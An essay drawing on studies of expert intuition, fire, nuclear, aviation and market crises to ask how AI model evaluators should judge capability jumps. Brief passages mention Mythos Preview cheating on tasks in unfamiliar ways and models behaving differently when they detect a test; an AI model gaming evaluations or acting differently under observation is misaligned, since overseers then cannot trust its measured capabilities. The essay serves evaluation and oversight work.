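Klein's best-known model of skilled intuition came from a study of commanders at fires, which he and two colleagues published in 1986. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was enough, rather than weighing two as the researchers had expected. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

1. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar type, drawing on more than a decade of real and imagined fires.
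2. A plausible action comes to mind with that recognition.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular building, to see whether it would work.
4. If it would, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to modify it.
5. If no easy change would fix it, the commander takes the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

The process is fast because the commander stops at the first acceptable action. It is also more careful than a gut reaction, since imagining the action first can expose a bad idea. But the commander uses the same stored experience to recognise the fire and to imagine the outcome. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the structure's heat shielding had suffered unexpected damage. A commander there could have imagined the plan carefully and still been wrong, because the commander would have pictured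 a building with intact shielding.

Experts have some protection against this. Klein regards noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and some physicians are good at realising that a patient fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein think people are much better at noticing a broken pattern in the world than an intuition of their own that has no good basis.

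### Keeping, stretching or replacing an explanation

Gary Klein's data-frame theory describes what people do once they have noticed something odd. A frame is the explanation a person currently uses, such as a story, a diagnosis or a mental map. It accounts for the data so far and guides what the person looks for next. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Klein's website, defines making sense of a situation as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), distinguishes six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing frames, seeking a new one, and reframing.

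Suppose the water-utility team believes that models can't carry out attacks with many steps, and then model B completes one with ten. The team could preserve its explanation by deciding that the solution had leaked into B's training data, or elaborate it by adding that models can manage long attacks on familiar types of network. If someone notices that B recovered from an error that no published solution contains, the team may question the explanation. It can then compare a leak with a real gain in skill by testing B on a network that staff built last week. If B succeeds on some new networks and fails on others for no clear reason, neither explanation fits and the team has to seek another. Once it has one, it reframes, which includes going back to results it had dismissed as flukes.

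Keeping an explanation is often right, since test answers do leak, but it becomes dangerous when the team finds a separate excuse for each new surprise. Sieck and colleagues list several ways people protect a failing frame, including playing down contradictory data and explaining it away.

They also tested whether experience makes people more likely to question a frame. Their participants included specialists in military information operations, trained novices and laypeople. One scenario came from Kosovo, where US forces escorted a bus that took Serb students to college. After the forces reduced the escort, the number of riders fell from 60 to 80 a day to 10. The students' mothers were deciding whether they rode, though officers at the time had assumed the students decided for themselves. Five of the 17 participants with field experience asked whether someone other than the students was influencing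 the decision, compared with 3 of the 43 without it.

That is a large relative difference, and asking the question took no technical knowledge. But 12 of the 17 experienced participants didn't ask it, and only three people in the whole experiment suggested the right answer. In another scenario, about an Afghan governor who was meeting enemies of the United States, people with field experience considered an average of 1.4 hypotheses, compared with 0.8 for trained novices. Yet the two groups' initial confidence was almost the same, at 71 and 69, while laypeople averaged 53. Sieck and colleagues call the evidence on whether experts get stuck less often "quite mixed". A team that consults an experienced evaluator is more likely to hear the right question, but it shouldn't rely on that.

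### When the rules of the game change

In a study recounted by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in *Inflexibility of Experts*, Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play modified versions of the card game bridge against a computer. Changes that affected only how the game looked disrupted novices more, while changes to its deep structure disrupted experts more. *Expertise as mental set* reports that experts had more trouble than novices adapting to a version with a new bidding procedure. The usual explanation is that experts have practised their procedures until they run automatically, which makes them hard to suppress.

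The experts still outperformed the novices in the modified bridge game. Suppose new rules cut an expert's score from 90 to 65 and a novice's from 50 to 45. The expert has lost five times as much but is still the better player. Experts may therefore need to lower their confidence more than novices do, but the bridge result is not a reason for a team to prefer newcomers.

Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules create a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. This is a fair criticism of the claim that expertise makes people rigid, but it matters less for evaluators. The bridge players knew that the rules had changed, but evaluators keep the same job title and tools after a jump, so they may not notice that their task has partly become a new game.

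A 1991 study cited in *Expertise as mental set* offers a closer parallel from professional work. Accountants and novices read about a new tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions, and the expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly. This suggests that a strong habit can sometimes cancel the advantage of knowing more.

Chess players can meet an unusual position under the ordinary rules, which avoids the problem of testing them on a new game. In one experiment by Saariluoma, six players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the better solution only 11% of the time. A matched group of six saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better one 69% of the time. The better solution was within the players' ability, but the familiar one had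 stopped them from looking for it. Anything that works well enough can have this effect, because people have no failure to prompt them to look for something better.

In chess experiments, Bilalić and colleagues found that a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger experts, so rigidity doesn't simply grow with skill. It may be worst among people who are good enough to have firm habits but know few alternatives.

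Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, attributes experts' rigidity to cognitive entrenchment, a high level of stability in their schemas (the organised knowledge they use to interpret their field). Dane argues that entrenchment depends on people's working environment and where they direct their attention, as well as their expertise, so experts can avoid much of the rigidity.

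*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts perform a procedure quickly and accurately as long as conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why each step works, so they can change the procedure or invent a new one. Someone who grows flowers by following instructions in a climate-controlled greenhouse may get excellent results for years without learning what the plants need, whereas a farmer who has worked through droughts and plant diseases has had to learn this.

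Routine skill can be remarkable but very narrow. Hatano and Inagaki describe experts who calculate on an imagined abacus and can repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but have ordinary memory for letters or the names of fruit.

They tentatively propose three influences on which kind of expert a person becomes. When the work varies naturally, people have to adjust their methods and observe the results. Low stakes leave them free to experiment, whereas rewards for good results encourage them to stay with the safe method. Colleagues who value understanding will ask for explanations, even if that slows the work. These proposals were largely speculative in 1984. Evaluation teams that run a standard set of tests before each commercial release seem closer to the greenhouse in all three respects, although the models themselves introduce some variation.

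### Training pilots for surprise

Airline pilots often practise a fixed set of emergencies and know what is coming, because regulators require standardised checks. Researchers found in simulator tests that when an event surprised pilots, they had considerable difficulty applying procedures they had learned. The pilots could carry out the procedures but had never had to work out that one was needed.

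A simulator experiment in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 8,400 flying hours, practised in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in total, with a failed engine or a failed rudder. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same runs in blocks. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied their timing, the side affected and the wind. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

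The main test took place at a different simulated airport. After the pilots began their take-off, one engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, strong thrust from the good engine would roll and turn the aircraft more than the controls could counter. Pilots had to recognise that a normal slow landing would be dangerous and that adding power could increase the danger. Both groups had practised with uneven thrust, but neither had practised a landing like this.

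| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Came down elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |
| Power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Time to identify the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

If the two kinds of practice were equally good, a gap in landings this large would occur by chance in about one in 180 experiments. The pilots with varied practice had an advantage when they had to foresee how the engine failure would affect the landing, but they had not identified the failure any faster. Three pilots from the other group added power as they lost control of the roll, which made the problem worse.

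The pilots given varied practice took longer to identify some failures while they were learning, so a company that judged the training by performance during the session would have chosen the wrong method.

Varied practice had no clear benefit when the surprise was unrelated to anything the pilots had practised. Before the main test, both groups faced an airspeed indicator that slowly drifted from the true speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the other group took 136, a difference well within chance, though with so few pilots the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Varied practice helped the pilots apply the principles they had practised to a new situation, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it makes people better at handling surprises in general. The main test also followed soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long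 the effect would last.

### What might carry over for model evaluators

These findings come from studies of commanders, card players, officers and pilots, so applying them to people who evaluate AI models is an inference. The two conditions for trustworthy intuition are still a reasonable way to sort an evaluator's skills.

Skill in designing tests may carry over well. Evaluators usually learn within hours or days that a task is broken, because competent people can't solve it or a model gets full marks by taking a shortcut. Many of these faults have the same causes whether the model is weak or strong. Someone who has found a hundred of them has had both cues and feedback to learn from, and a jump in capability changes only some of the cues.

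Reading transcripts is similar, but there is more reason to doubt that the skill carries over. An experienced reader can often see that a model failed because it lacked a tool, and can check by supplying the tool and running the task again. But stronger models may produce new kinds of transcript, as Mythos Preview did when it cheated in unfamiliar ways. A reader who knows only the old ways of cheating could miss new ones, although an adaptive expert who understands why models cheat would have a better chance of spotting them.

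A sense of what models cannot do is probably the skill least likely to carry over after a jump, even if it was excellent for the previous generation. An evaluator who had watched hundreds of long attacks fail after the fourth step would have learned a real pattern from fast, clear feedback, and would have good reason to be confident. A jump can end that pattern without any visible sign, since the new model accepts the same prompts and writes in much the same style. The evaluator would then remain just as confident as before. This is a reason for caution about the staff impressions that Anthropic relied on in April 2026, which were based on about six weeks with the new model and much longer with weaker ones.

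A team can test this intuition quickly. Before each run, evaluators can write down whether they expect the model to fail and how sure they are. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% chance of failure on each of 20 tasks, and the model fails only 12. If the evaluator were well calibrated and the tasks independent, 12 or fewer failures would occur in about one of every 2,400 such sets of tasks. The team could therefore learn within a day that the old intuition no longer holds, long before anyone knows the model's limits.

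The pilot experiment also suggests a way to train evaluators. They could judge a mix of cases from several generations of models, without knowing which model produced each one, instead of rehearsing the standard assessment. The tools, time limits and prompts would vary. Some surprising results would reflect a real gain in skill and others a leaked answer or a faulty test, so neither explanation would always be right. Evaluators would commit to an explanation before learning the correct one. If Hatano and Inagaki are right about rewards, this practice should be kept separate from release decisions, so that a slow or mistaken answer has few consequences.

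Such training would rely on past jumps and on faults that people already understand. By analogy with the drifting airspeed indicator, it might not help at all with a route to harm unlike any in the exercises.

### Judgments that get no feedback

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that threat assessors may lack the feedback needed to build skill. Bridge players learn the result of a hand within minutes and pilots see at once how an aircraft responds, so both had real skill to carry over. A threat assessment concerns rare harms that may take years to occur. Kahneman and Klein observe that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get useful feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at short-term judgments can then make them overconfident about long-term ones.

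The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% for each model released, when the true figure is 5%. Ten releases pass without one. The probability of that outcome is about 90% if the risk is 1% and 60% if it is 5%, so it favours the mistaken estimate by a factor of 1.5. The evaluator now has more experience and a clean record, but is slightly more confident in the wrong estimate.

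Safeguards make the feedback less informative. If a team judges a model dangerous and restricts it, and no harm follows, the team can't tell whether the restriction prevented the harm or was unnecessary. The typhoid doctor had the opposite problem, because his actions made his predictions come true. In both cases the outcome is poor evidence of the person's skill.

One alternative to expert intuition is a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which mechanical predictions beat professionals in 63, did worse in 8, and showed no difference in 65. Formulas do well where cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. But they need a reliable measure of the outcome, a stock of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete. An assessment of catastrophic risk after a capability jump may lack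 all of these.

The objection is stronger for some parts of an assessment than for others. In the water-utility case, the team can find out within days whether model B discovers flaws that staff have hidden in copies of the remote-access software, and evaluators who have made many such predictions may have earned some trust. The same evaluators may never have learned that they were wrong on questions like whether the gang would try an attack, or whether it would get from the office network to the pumps unnoticed, so their seniority is no reason to trust their intuition on those questions.

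## What do disasters show about improvised judgment?

An evaluator may wait years to learn that a threat assessment was wrong, while people in a forest fire or a damaged aircraft usually discover their mistakes within minutes. But people in these disasters have to act before they know what is happening. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick (1993) calls the effort to work out what is happening "sensemaking". People look back at recent events, find an explanation their colleagues can share, and act on it, which changes what they see next. A group has to agree on what it is facing before it can usefully decide where to go.

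### Mann Gulch, 1949

On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers parachuted into Mann Gulch, a steep valley in Montana, to fight a wildfire. A local fire guard who had been fighting it alone joined them. Spotters on the plane expected the crew to control the fire by 10 the next morning. At about 5:40 p.m. the men were walking down the gulch towards the Missouri River, where they could attack the fire from a safer side. Minutes later the foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and blocked their way to the river.

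Dodge turned the crew back up the gulch, and about eight minutes later he told them to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes after that, he lit the grass in front of him and urged them to lie down with him in the burnt patch, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped through a gap in the rock below the ridge. The other 13 men died.

*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993), a report for the US Forest Service, reconstructs the race between the firefighters and the fire from survivors' accounts, the terrain, the weather and models of how fire spreads.

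| Stretch | Crew (feet per minute) | Fire (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| From the turnaround to where they dropped their tools, 5:45 to 5:53 | 170 | 170–280 |
| From there to Dodge's escape fire, 5:53 to 5:55 | 360 | 360–610 |
| Beyond the escape fire, for the slowest men | about 400 | 600–750 |

The men went faster on each stretch, but the fire still gained on them. They were leaving the timber for dry grass, where the wind was stronger and fire spreads faster. Rothermel thinks they may not have realised what that change meant. The figures are estimates that nobody can verify.

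Weick argues that the crew lost two things at once, one of which was their explanation of the fire. As it behaved less and less like a fire they could control by morning, they looked to each other for clues. Dodge had stopped for a meal and another man was taking photographs, which misled the crew into thinking the fire wasn't serious.

The crew's system of roles also broke down. Normally the foreman led and chose the route, while his deputy walked at the back, repeated orders and checked that everyone understood them. When Dodge went to scout ahead, he put the deputy in front, which left nobody at the back. The order to drop tools then took away the equipment that identified them as firefighters. By the time Dodge lit his fire, the men no longer saw him as the leader of a crew, and his order sounded mad. Weick calls this a cosmology episode, in which people lose both their sense of what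 is happening and the means of rebuilding it.

The argument involves a feedback loop between organisation and shared understanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of organisation a group loses reduces its shared understanding by 0.9 points, and that each point of lost understanding reduces its organisation by 0.9 points. An initial loss of 10 points of organisation then grows to about 53. Weick suggests that a group is more resilient if confusion makes its members pay more attention to one another. If each point of lost understanding therefore restores 0.9 points of organisation, the same initial loss shrinks to about 5.5 points.

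Weick also recommends that members be able to improvise with whatever is at hand and know one another's roles well enough to take over a vacant one. They should doubt that their knowledge is complete, and trust one another enough to report honestly what they see.

### Was Weick right about the fire?

Weick relied on a single source, Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992), which his critic Thomas Basbøll thinks he misread. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), Basbøll points out that smokejumpers called all their fires "ten o'clock fires", in line with a Forest Service policy from the 1930s. The label is therefore weak evidence of how they judged this one. Maclean also writes that the crew had stopped expecting to finish by morning even before the fire cut them off, and that the fire turned deadly while they couldn't see it.

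This is a strong objection to the claim that the men clung to a belief and ignored the signs against it, but they seem to have underestimated the danger. Sallee told the official inquiry that he had looked at the fire after landing and "decided it wasn't bad", and both he and Rumsey said the crew was not worried shortly before it turned around.

Basbøll's objection about the tools is also persuasive. In *Hang On to Your Tools?* (2009), he compares Weick's account with another that Weick published in 1996. In the first, the men ignored Dodge because they had dropped their tools and lost their identity as a crew, but in the second, the fire caught them because they had not dropped their tools. Maclean wrote that most of them did drop their tools and were still too slow. Rothermel notes that the official report places all the tools within a 100-foot circle, so the crew was probably still together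 when they dropped them.

Time pressure may explain the refusal more simply. Rothermel estimates that the main fire was only 15 to 30 seconds behind Dodge when he stopped to light his own. Even a well-organised crew that trusted its foreman might have refused an order none of them had heard before. The official board thought the men would have lived if they had followed him, so a better judgment was possible even then. But nothing in the record shows whether stronger roles would have led the men to follow him.

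Gail Whiteman and William Cooper conclude in *Ecological Sensemaking* (2011) that earlier accounts gave too little weight to the landscape, and that people who can't read its subtle signs are vulnerable without knowing it. The change from timber to grass was plausibly one such sign. An evaluation team that accepted Weick's account would work on its roles and trust, while one that accepted Whiteman and Cooper's would recruit people who know the material in detail. Both sound sensible, but we can't tell from this fire which matters more.

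### Fukushima Daini, 2011

The staff of Fukushima Daini, a Japanese nuclear plant, had days to correct their explanation. The plant is about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, where reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011. All four of Daini's reactors shut down automatically in the earthquake, and operators began cooling them by the usual procedures. The tsunami then flooded seaside buildings that held the pumps and electrical panels for removing heat. Kawamura and Narabayashi (2021), in *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response*, report that Units 1, 2 and 4 lost every normal means of removing heat. Reactors keep producing heat after they shut down, so the operators could no longer expect a routine shutdown.

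At Unit 1, staff began with equipment that still worked, using a steam-driven pump to put water into the reactor. At midnight they switched to a water system that its designers had not intended for emergency cooling. This protected the fuel but left the heat inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. At 5:22 the next morning, the pool that absorbs steam there reached 100°C and could no longer keep the pressure down. Within about two hours, staff were also using the improvised water supply to spray the containment. By evening they had prepared to vent it in case the pressure rose too far.

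Other staff had meanwhile inspected the damage in the dark, during tsunami alerts, to find which pumps they could save. Masuda (2014), the plant's former superintendent, describes the work in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima*. Replacement motors came by military aircraft and truck. About 200 people laid 9 kilometres of heavy cable within a day, a job that would normally take 20 people more than a month. Unit 1's heat removal restarted early on March 14, and all the reactors were in cold shutdown by 7:15 the next morning.

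Staff at the emergency centre used whiteboards to track the condition of each reactor's power, pumps and water supply, and to record a forecast of when the containment would reach its maximum working pressure. With this kind of forecast, staff can see how much time they have left to carry out a plan and notice when readings differ from the forecast. The centre also sent experienced operators to the control rooms, which freed the people there to concentrate on the reactors. Masuda advises leaders to pay attention to what they don't know as well as what they do.

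Masuda still rejected risky ideas while improvising. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* describes how he turned down a proposal that might have overloaded the cooling system of Unit 3, the only reactor that still had one. His team instead ran cable from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away. His own account shows that they later took some power from Unit 3's cooling building too, so he seems to have been keeping a safety margin there rather than ruling out any use of its power.

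*The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA* (Nakanishi, 2022) attributes Daini's survival partly to sensemaking and to psychological safety, people's confidence that they can speak up without punishment. These may well have helped, but Daini was also lucky. One external power line survived the earthquake, and part of one cooling building stayed dry. The disaster happened on a Friday afternoon, so about 500 people were there to respond. Because Daiichi suffered a station blackout, comparing the two plants is a poor test of whether Daini's managers used better methods. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from people who worked for the company that ran both plants.

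### United Airlines Flight 232, 1989

The crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had no procedure for losing all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls, because the systems were supposed to back one another up. When the engine in the tail failed on July 19, 1989, the crew began the checklist for an ordinary engine failure. Then the aircraft stopped responding to the controls. Pieces of the engine had disabled all three hydraulic systems, according to *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents.

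The pilots found that they could still steer with the two wing engines. Extra thrust on one side turned the aircraft towards the other, and changing the thrust on both sides affected its climb and descent. Captain Al Haynes accepted help from Dennis Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger, and Fitch worked the throttles while the others handled the remaining tasks. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. The NTSB counted 111 deaths among the 296 people on board.

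Pilots later tried the same landing in a simulator, and the NTSB concluded that training could not prepare crews to do it reliably. Varied practice can help pilots handle surprises related to what they have rehearsed, but this crew had to learn the aircraft's new behaviour while flying it. They could because each change of thrust had a visible effect, whereas Dodge's men had no chance to try his idea first.

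### New York's emergency operations centre, 2001

New York officials expected to coordinate any large emergency from a $13 million centre at 7 World Trade Center, which had room for as many as 68 agencies. On September 11, 2001, they had to leave it after the attack on the towers next door, and the building collapsed that afternoon. Yet *Strength of a City*, published by the Social Science Research Council, reports that the emergency work and its management continued without interruption through the most intense phase. Within 72 hours the city had set up a substitute centre on Pier 92, according to CTG, a research centre in Albany that studies technology in government.

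The city had already booked the pier for a bioterrorism exercise due on September 12. The exercise left officials with a suitable space and people who were used to working together, although they had not booked the pier in anticipation of losing the centre. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf call advance planning the backbone of disaster response and say that creativity helps people adapt to conditions planners did not foresee.

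Rebuilding the centre did not solve every coordination problem, and it could not repair relationships that were already poor. Small Wars Journal's *Responding to Urban Disasters, Post Two* argues that the response had no overall manager to settle tensions between organisations, and that rivalry between the police and fire departments had hurt cooperation for years. New York's response therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that an organisation can lose its headquarters and keep working if the relationships between its people survive.

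### Do threatened groups become rigid?

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, a general account of how people respond to danger. They argued that a threatened group takes in less information, relies more on what it already knows, and concentrates control among fewer people. This can work well when the danger is familiar, because the group's usual response suits it. In new conditions the same response may be wrong, and the group is less likely to notice because it is taking in less information.

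Laboratory tests support only part of the thesis. In a management simulation in 1985, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly found that threat narrowed groups' use of information but did not centralise control. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas reported in 1991 that stress made group members, even those with high status, more open to information from others. Stress in a laboratory is much milder than in a wildfire, so these results may not hold in an emergency.

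The disasters fit that conclusion better than the full thesis. At Mann Gulch, the men did fall back on running, but control broke down as each man made his own choice. At Daini, the emergency centre set priorities for the whole plant while collecting information from every unit. Haynes remained captain and brought another pilot into the cockpit.

An evaluation team can likewise give one person the power to stop a release while asking many people for evidence. The team needs to watch for controls that limit what it can learn, as Anthropic's restrictions did during the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview.

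### Fixed roles and freedom to improvise

Emergency services combine firm control with improvisation by using the incident command system, which Californian fire agencies developed after severe wildfires in 1970. One person commands the response, and others take charge of operations, planning, logistics and finance as the incident grows. The roles are the same at every incident, so people from different places can fill them without first negotiating who does what.

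Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied the system in a large Californian fire department and published their findings in 2001. They describe an organisation that changes shape during an emergency:

1. The first officer to arrive takes command and adds roles only as the incident needs them.
2. People move between roles, or leave one when it is no longer useful.
3. Someone with special knowledge can direct part of the work without formally taking over from the commander.
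4. If the plan fails, the commander can pull people back and reorganise them around a new one.

Firefighters may also depart from standard methods if they serve the commander's objective and don't endanger other crews. If a crew has orders to ventilate a roof and the usual ladder position is unsafe, it can choose another way up, because everyone else still knows what it is trying to do. But it has to tell the commander before it opens the roof, because the opening could draw the fire towards people inside.

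This addresses the problem Weick saw at Mann Gulch. If people expect the organisation to change, losing one arrangement needn't feel like losing the organisation. But the department Bigley and Roberts studied had practised the system for years, and a team that only copies its job titles shouldn't expect the same results. Daini's success isn't evidence for the system either, because the plant wasn't using it in March 2011. Kawamura and Narabayashi describe how Japanese nuclear emergency planning adopted it afterwards, partly because obtaining and moving supplies had been difficult.

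An evaluation team could borrow the fourth step by giving someone the job of withdrawing a threat model when it stops fitting the results, so that people testing one route to harm don't continue just because nobody has told them to stop. That person would need a current list of what each tester is assuming, much like Daini's whiteboards.

### Why famous cases mislead

These four disasters are not a random sample, because researchers write about improvisations that unexpectedly save lives and failures that kill many people. They have much less reason to write about a crew that followed its procedure and returned safely.

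An invented example shows how much this can distort the lesson. Suppose 200 crews face emergencies of equal difficulty, and half of them improvise.

| | Crews that improvised | Crews that followed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 100 | 100 |
| Survived | 30 | 50 |
| Survivals that become well known | 18 | 2 |
| Disasters that become well known | 14 | 10 |
| Success rate among well-known cases | 56% | 17% |

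Following procedure is the better choice here, with a survival rate of 50% against 30% for improvising. A reader who knew only the famous cases would conclude the opposite. More famous cases would not help, because writers would choose them in the same way.

The Butte fire in Idaho shows how preparation can save lives. It trapped 73 firefighters in August 1985, and Rothermel describes it as far more intense than the grass fire that killed the men at Mann Gulch. The crews went to safety zones larger than football fields, which they had cleared in advance, and stayed under reflective shelters for an hour or two. They had survival training, working radios and leaders who told them when to move. Five needed hospital treatment and nobody died. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the zones and shelters.

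Rothermel cautions that Dodge's crew were the first to attack a small fire, while the Butte crews were part of a large operation that had been under way for some time. The comparison is still evidence against treating improvisation as the main lesson of Mann Gulch. The Butte crews did not have to invent an escape because other people had already learned from earlier fires.

Outcomes are also poor evidence of the quality of a choice within a single disaster. Of the 15 men at Mann Gulch who did not join Dodge, only Sallee and Rumsey survived. They ignored the same advice as most of the dead, but they took the steep route up and happened to find a gap in the rock. If there had been no gap, later writers might have described their decision as panic. Maclean also found that the survivors remembered events before they reached safety less accurately than events afterward, so accounts of the decisions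 themselves are among the weakest evidence.

*Collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) applies Weick's idea to another fatal fire, which killed 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. A second fatal fire can show that the idea is useful for describing such events, but not how often crews lose their roles and explanations and survive anyway. In *Sensemaking Revisited*, Holt and Cornelissen (2014) note that the field concentrates on spectacular breakdowns, and ask whether Weick's reading of Mann Gulch has become a frame that researchers apply out of habit.

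Better evidence would come from following many crews through ordinary work and recording what they did before anyone knew the outcome. Data from a sample of wildland firefighters partly meet this standard, and they support the idea that groups perform more reliably when members look for small departures from what they expect and leaders build a fuller picture of the situation. Market crises leave a more complete record than fires do, because prices and trades survive from firms that failed as well as those that succeeded.

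### Where the comparison with AI evaluation fails

The people in these disasters got physical feedback on their judgments. Dodge learned within a minute or so whether his burnt patch would protect him. The pilots of Flight 232 could change the thrust and watch the aircraft turn, and Daini's staff could compare a forecast with the next pressure reading. Evaluators get similar feedback from capability tests, but seldom on their judgments about real-world harm. A team that keeps revising its estimate of that harm therefore isn't necessarily getting closer to the truth, even if it works as openly and flexibly as Daini's staff did.

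A fire also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a human attacker may change plans in response to safeguards. So evaluators can't assume that what they observe during an assessment will hold afterwards.

AI developers have an advantage over firefighters because they can often postpone the danger by delaying a release. Dodge had to try an untested idea because he would have died if he had waited. A team that can keep a model restricted for another week has less need to improvise, and less excuse for doing so. That advantage is smaller if staff are already using the model, as they were with early versions of Mythos Preview.

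Finally, everyone on Flight 232 knew that something had gone badly wrong, but a capability jump may not look like an emergency. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a closer parallel in this respect. Holt and Cornelissen recount how NASA staff saw debris at the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds into the launch and classed it as "in-family", the agency's term for problems it had met before, analysed and understood. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. An evaluator could make the same mistake by filing an odd transcript under a familiar kind of cheating.

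## What do market shocks show about judgment when models fail?

Finance has unusually good records of how models perform in conditions their data didn't cover. Funds learn the value of their investments daily, and economic forecasters can compare their predictions with official figures within about a year. Researchers can therefore check whether people explained a failure correctly and whether changing course helped them.

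### The quant funds in August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use computer models to choose shares. Many buy the shares their model ranks highly and bet against an equal value of shares it ranks poorly, so that a general rise or fall in the market should cancel out. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds suddenly suffered heavy losses, which press reports put at 5% to 30% for the month so far. The main US share index nevertheless rose on both of the first two days of heavy losses.

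Because the funds kept their trades secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day the strategy buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best, on the theory that prices partly reverse. With borrowing typical of the time, it gained 2.0% on Monday, lost 4.6%, 11.3% and 11.4% on the next three days, and gained 23.7% on Friday.

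Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold their holdings in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds had made many of the same bets, so these sales cost them money too. They cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further against all the funds holding those bets. Khandani and Lo call this response "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

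The simulated returns let us compare what a fund could have done. The last column shows what would have happened if Friday had been as bad as Thursday.

| Fund's choice | Result for the week | Result if Friday had repeated Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its full positions | −1.7% | −36.8% |
| Halved them before Thursday | −7.8% | −25.4% |
| Closed them before Thursday | −14.0% | −14.0% |
| Closed them after Thursday | −25.4% | −25.4% |

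These figures add up the daily returns and ignore trading costs. Holding on turned out best, but it would have been the worst choice if the selling had continued through Friday, and nobody knew on Wednesday night whether it would. Some funds had no choice, because their lenders could demand repayment. A manager who halved the fund's positions lost more than one who did nothing, but may still have made the better decision.

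### What managers concluded within days

On August 9, while the losses were still mounting, Matthew Rothman, an analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, published a report attributing them to funds selling shares to reduce their borrowing. By August 14, Clifford Asness, the founder of AQR Capital Management, had told investors that too many funds were using the same strategy and that the models still worked, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Another Hedge Fund Reports Trouble* (2007).

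Goldman Sachs (2007) announced on August 13 that market prices were lower than the fundamentals justified. Its Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost about 28% in a few weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *$3 billion is added to a Goldman Sachs hedge fund* (2007). Goldman put $2 billion into the fund, and outside investors added about $1 billion. But Goldman also cut the fund's leverage from 6 times to 3.5 times, according to *Goldman Sachs acts to support troubled fund*. It was betting on its explanation while limiting the damage if it was wrong. The fund gained 12% the following week, according to InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007), and Goldman's own profit had reached $320 million by the end of the quarter, according to Euromoney's *AI market round up*.

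Asness gave several reasons, which Time reprinted, for blaming a rush to sell instead of bad stock picking. The losses were very large. The strategies also fell, and later rose, in nearly straight lines through the trading day, as happens when someone is working through a big order. Approaches that usually offset each other, such as buying cheap shares and buying recent winners, lost money together. The size of the losses is weak evidence, since a broken model could lose just as much. The other two observations are much stronger evidence, because bad stock picking would be unlikely to produce them.

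Fund managers had an interest in saying that their models were sound, but the quick rebound supports their claim. Ten years later, AQR's *The August of Our Discontent* (2017) still described the episode as a liquidity crisis, in which too many people wanted to make the same trades at once, rather than a fundamental change. It added that, as far as Asness knew, nobody had predicted the crisis. AQR had since developed warning tools, but they were better at recognising a sell-off under way than at forecasting one.

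The funds had gradually become more vulnerable as returns on their strategy fell. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 returns, a fund in 2007 would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital, compared with twice in 1998. The funds' models for picking shares still worked after August, but their risk models had left out the effects the funds could have on one another. Asness wrote that "there is a new risk factor in our world and it is us".

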